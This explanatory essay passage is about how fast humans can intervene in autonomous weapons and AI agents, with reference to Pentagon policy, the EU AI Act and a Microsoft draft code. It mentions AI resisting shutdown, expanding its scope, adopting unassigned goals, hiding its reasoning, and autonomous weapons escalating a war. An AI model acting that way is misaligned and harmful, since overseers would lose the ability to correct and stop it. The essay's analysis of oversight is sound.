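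This problem is most serious in war. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash. Two countries might deploy autonomous weapons that respond to each other faster than people can follow. If one system mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other fires back, and the fighting spreads before either government understands how it began. Nobody can halt both armies or reverse the deaths, whereas an exchange can halt trading and cancel bad trades.

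Each country may see the danger of removing human approval and still feel unable to wait for it. If approval takes a minute and the enemy's weapons can fire within a second, the country could lose its own weapons before they fire. If both countries remove human approval for this reason, neither gains an advantage and both face a greater risk of accidental war.

No known flash war has occurred, so the argument depends on analogy and simulation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reported a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single game cannot show how likely this is. Real forces take time to move, and a government can limit the damage by giving autonomous weapons only short-range, defensive tasks. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is much less likely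 to start a war than an autonomous bomber.

US policy, set out in the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases, including against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle.

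The directive also requires weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. This limits how long a weapon can act alone, but the directive does not specify how much time an operator must have to stop it.

International talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014, mostly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many participants support "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Liu and Xu note that the phrase has no universally accepted definition and is not part of the laws of war, and that the United States considers it too subjective.

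The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. A year before that conference, the United States and Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons that 156 countries supported in a UN committee. Even if countries agree to negotiate a treaty, they will need a way to check one another's software.

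Countries are more likely to agree to slow machines down where waiting does little harm and a mistake would be disastrous for everyone. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily verify that the other is doing so. But both have submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so neither gains much by letting a machine launch first. A crew defending a ship against a missile seconds away has much less time to wait.

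### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to choose job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, detect problems, override their output and stop them safely. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

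The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many AI agents may not count as high-risk. They also argue that the Act obliges developers to design oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the organisations using a system to carry them out.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time within which a person must be able to intervene. A stop button that takes three hours to reach could satisfy its wording, although a regulator might object if the system does harm quickly. Technical standards under the Act could still add response times. The Act, as adopted in 2024, does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally giving developers up to 15 days after they learn of one, or 10 days if someone has died.

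Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. Under its four main constraints, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe them, a model must never:

- resist correction or shutdown
- expand the scope of its work without permission
- adopt goals that nobody gave it
- hide its reasoning from human auditors

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

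These constraints do not include a response time either. A model that accepts shutdown removes one possible source of delay, but somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask who can shut a system down and who is accountable for failing to do so. They want each AI company to publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long to check them, and to show that it has used or tested its power to stop them.

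Rules can be more specific. The UN regulation on automated driving, for example, usually gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. A regulator could similarly require companies to estimate how much time they would have to stop an AI agent before it caused the worst harms, and to measure their response times in unannounced drills. If staff took three hours to stop an agent, the company would have to delay the agent's irreversible actions by more than three hours or revoke its permission to take them.
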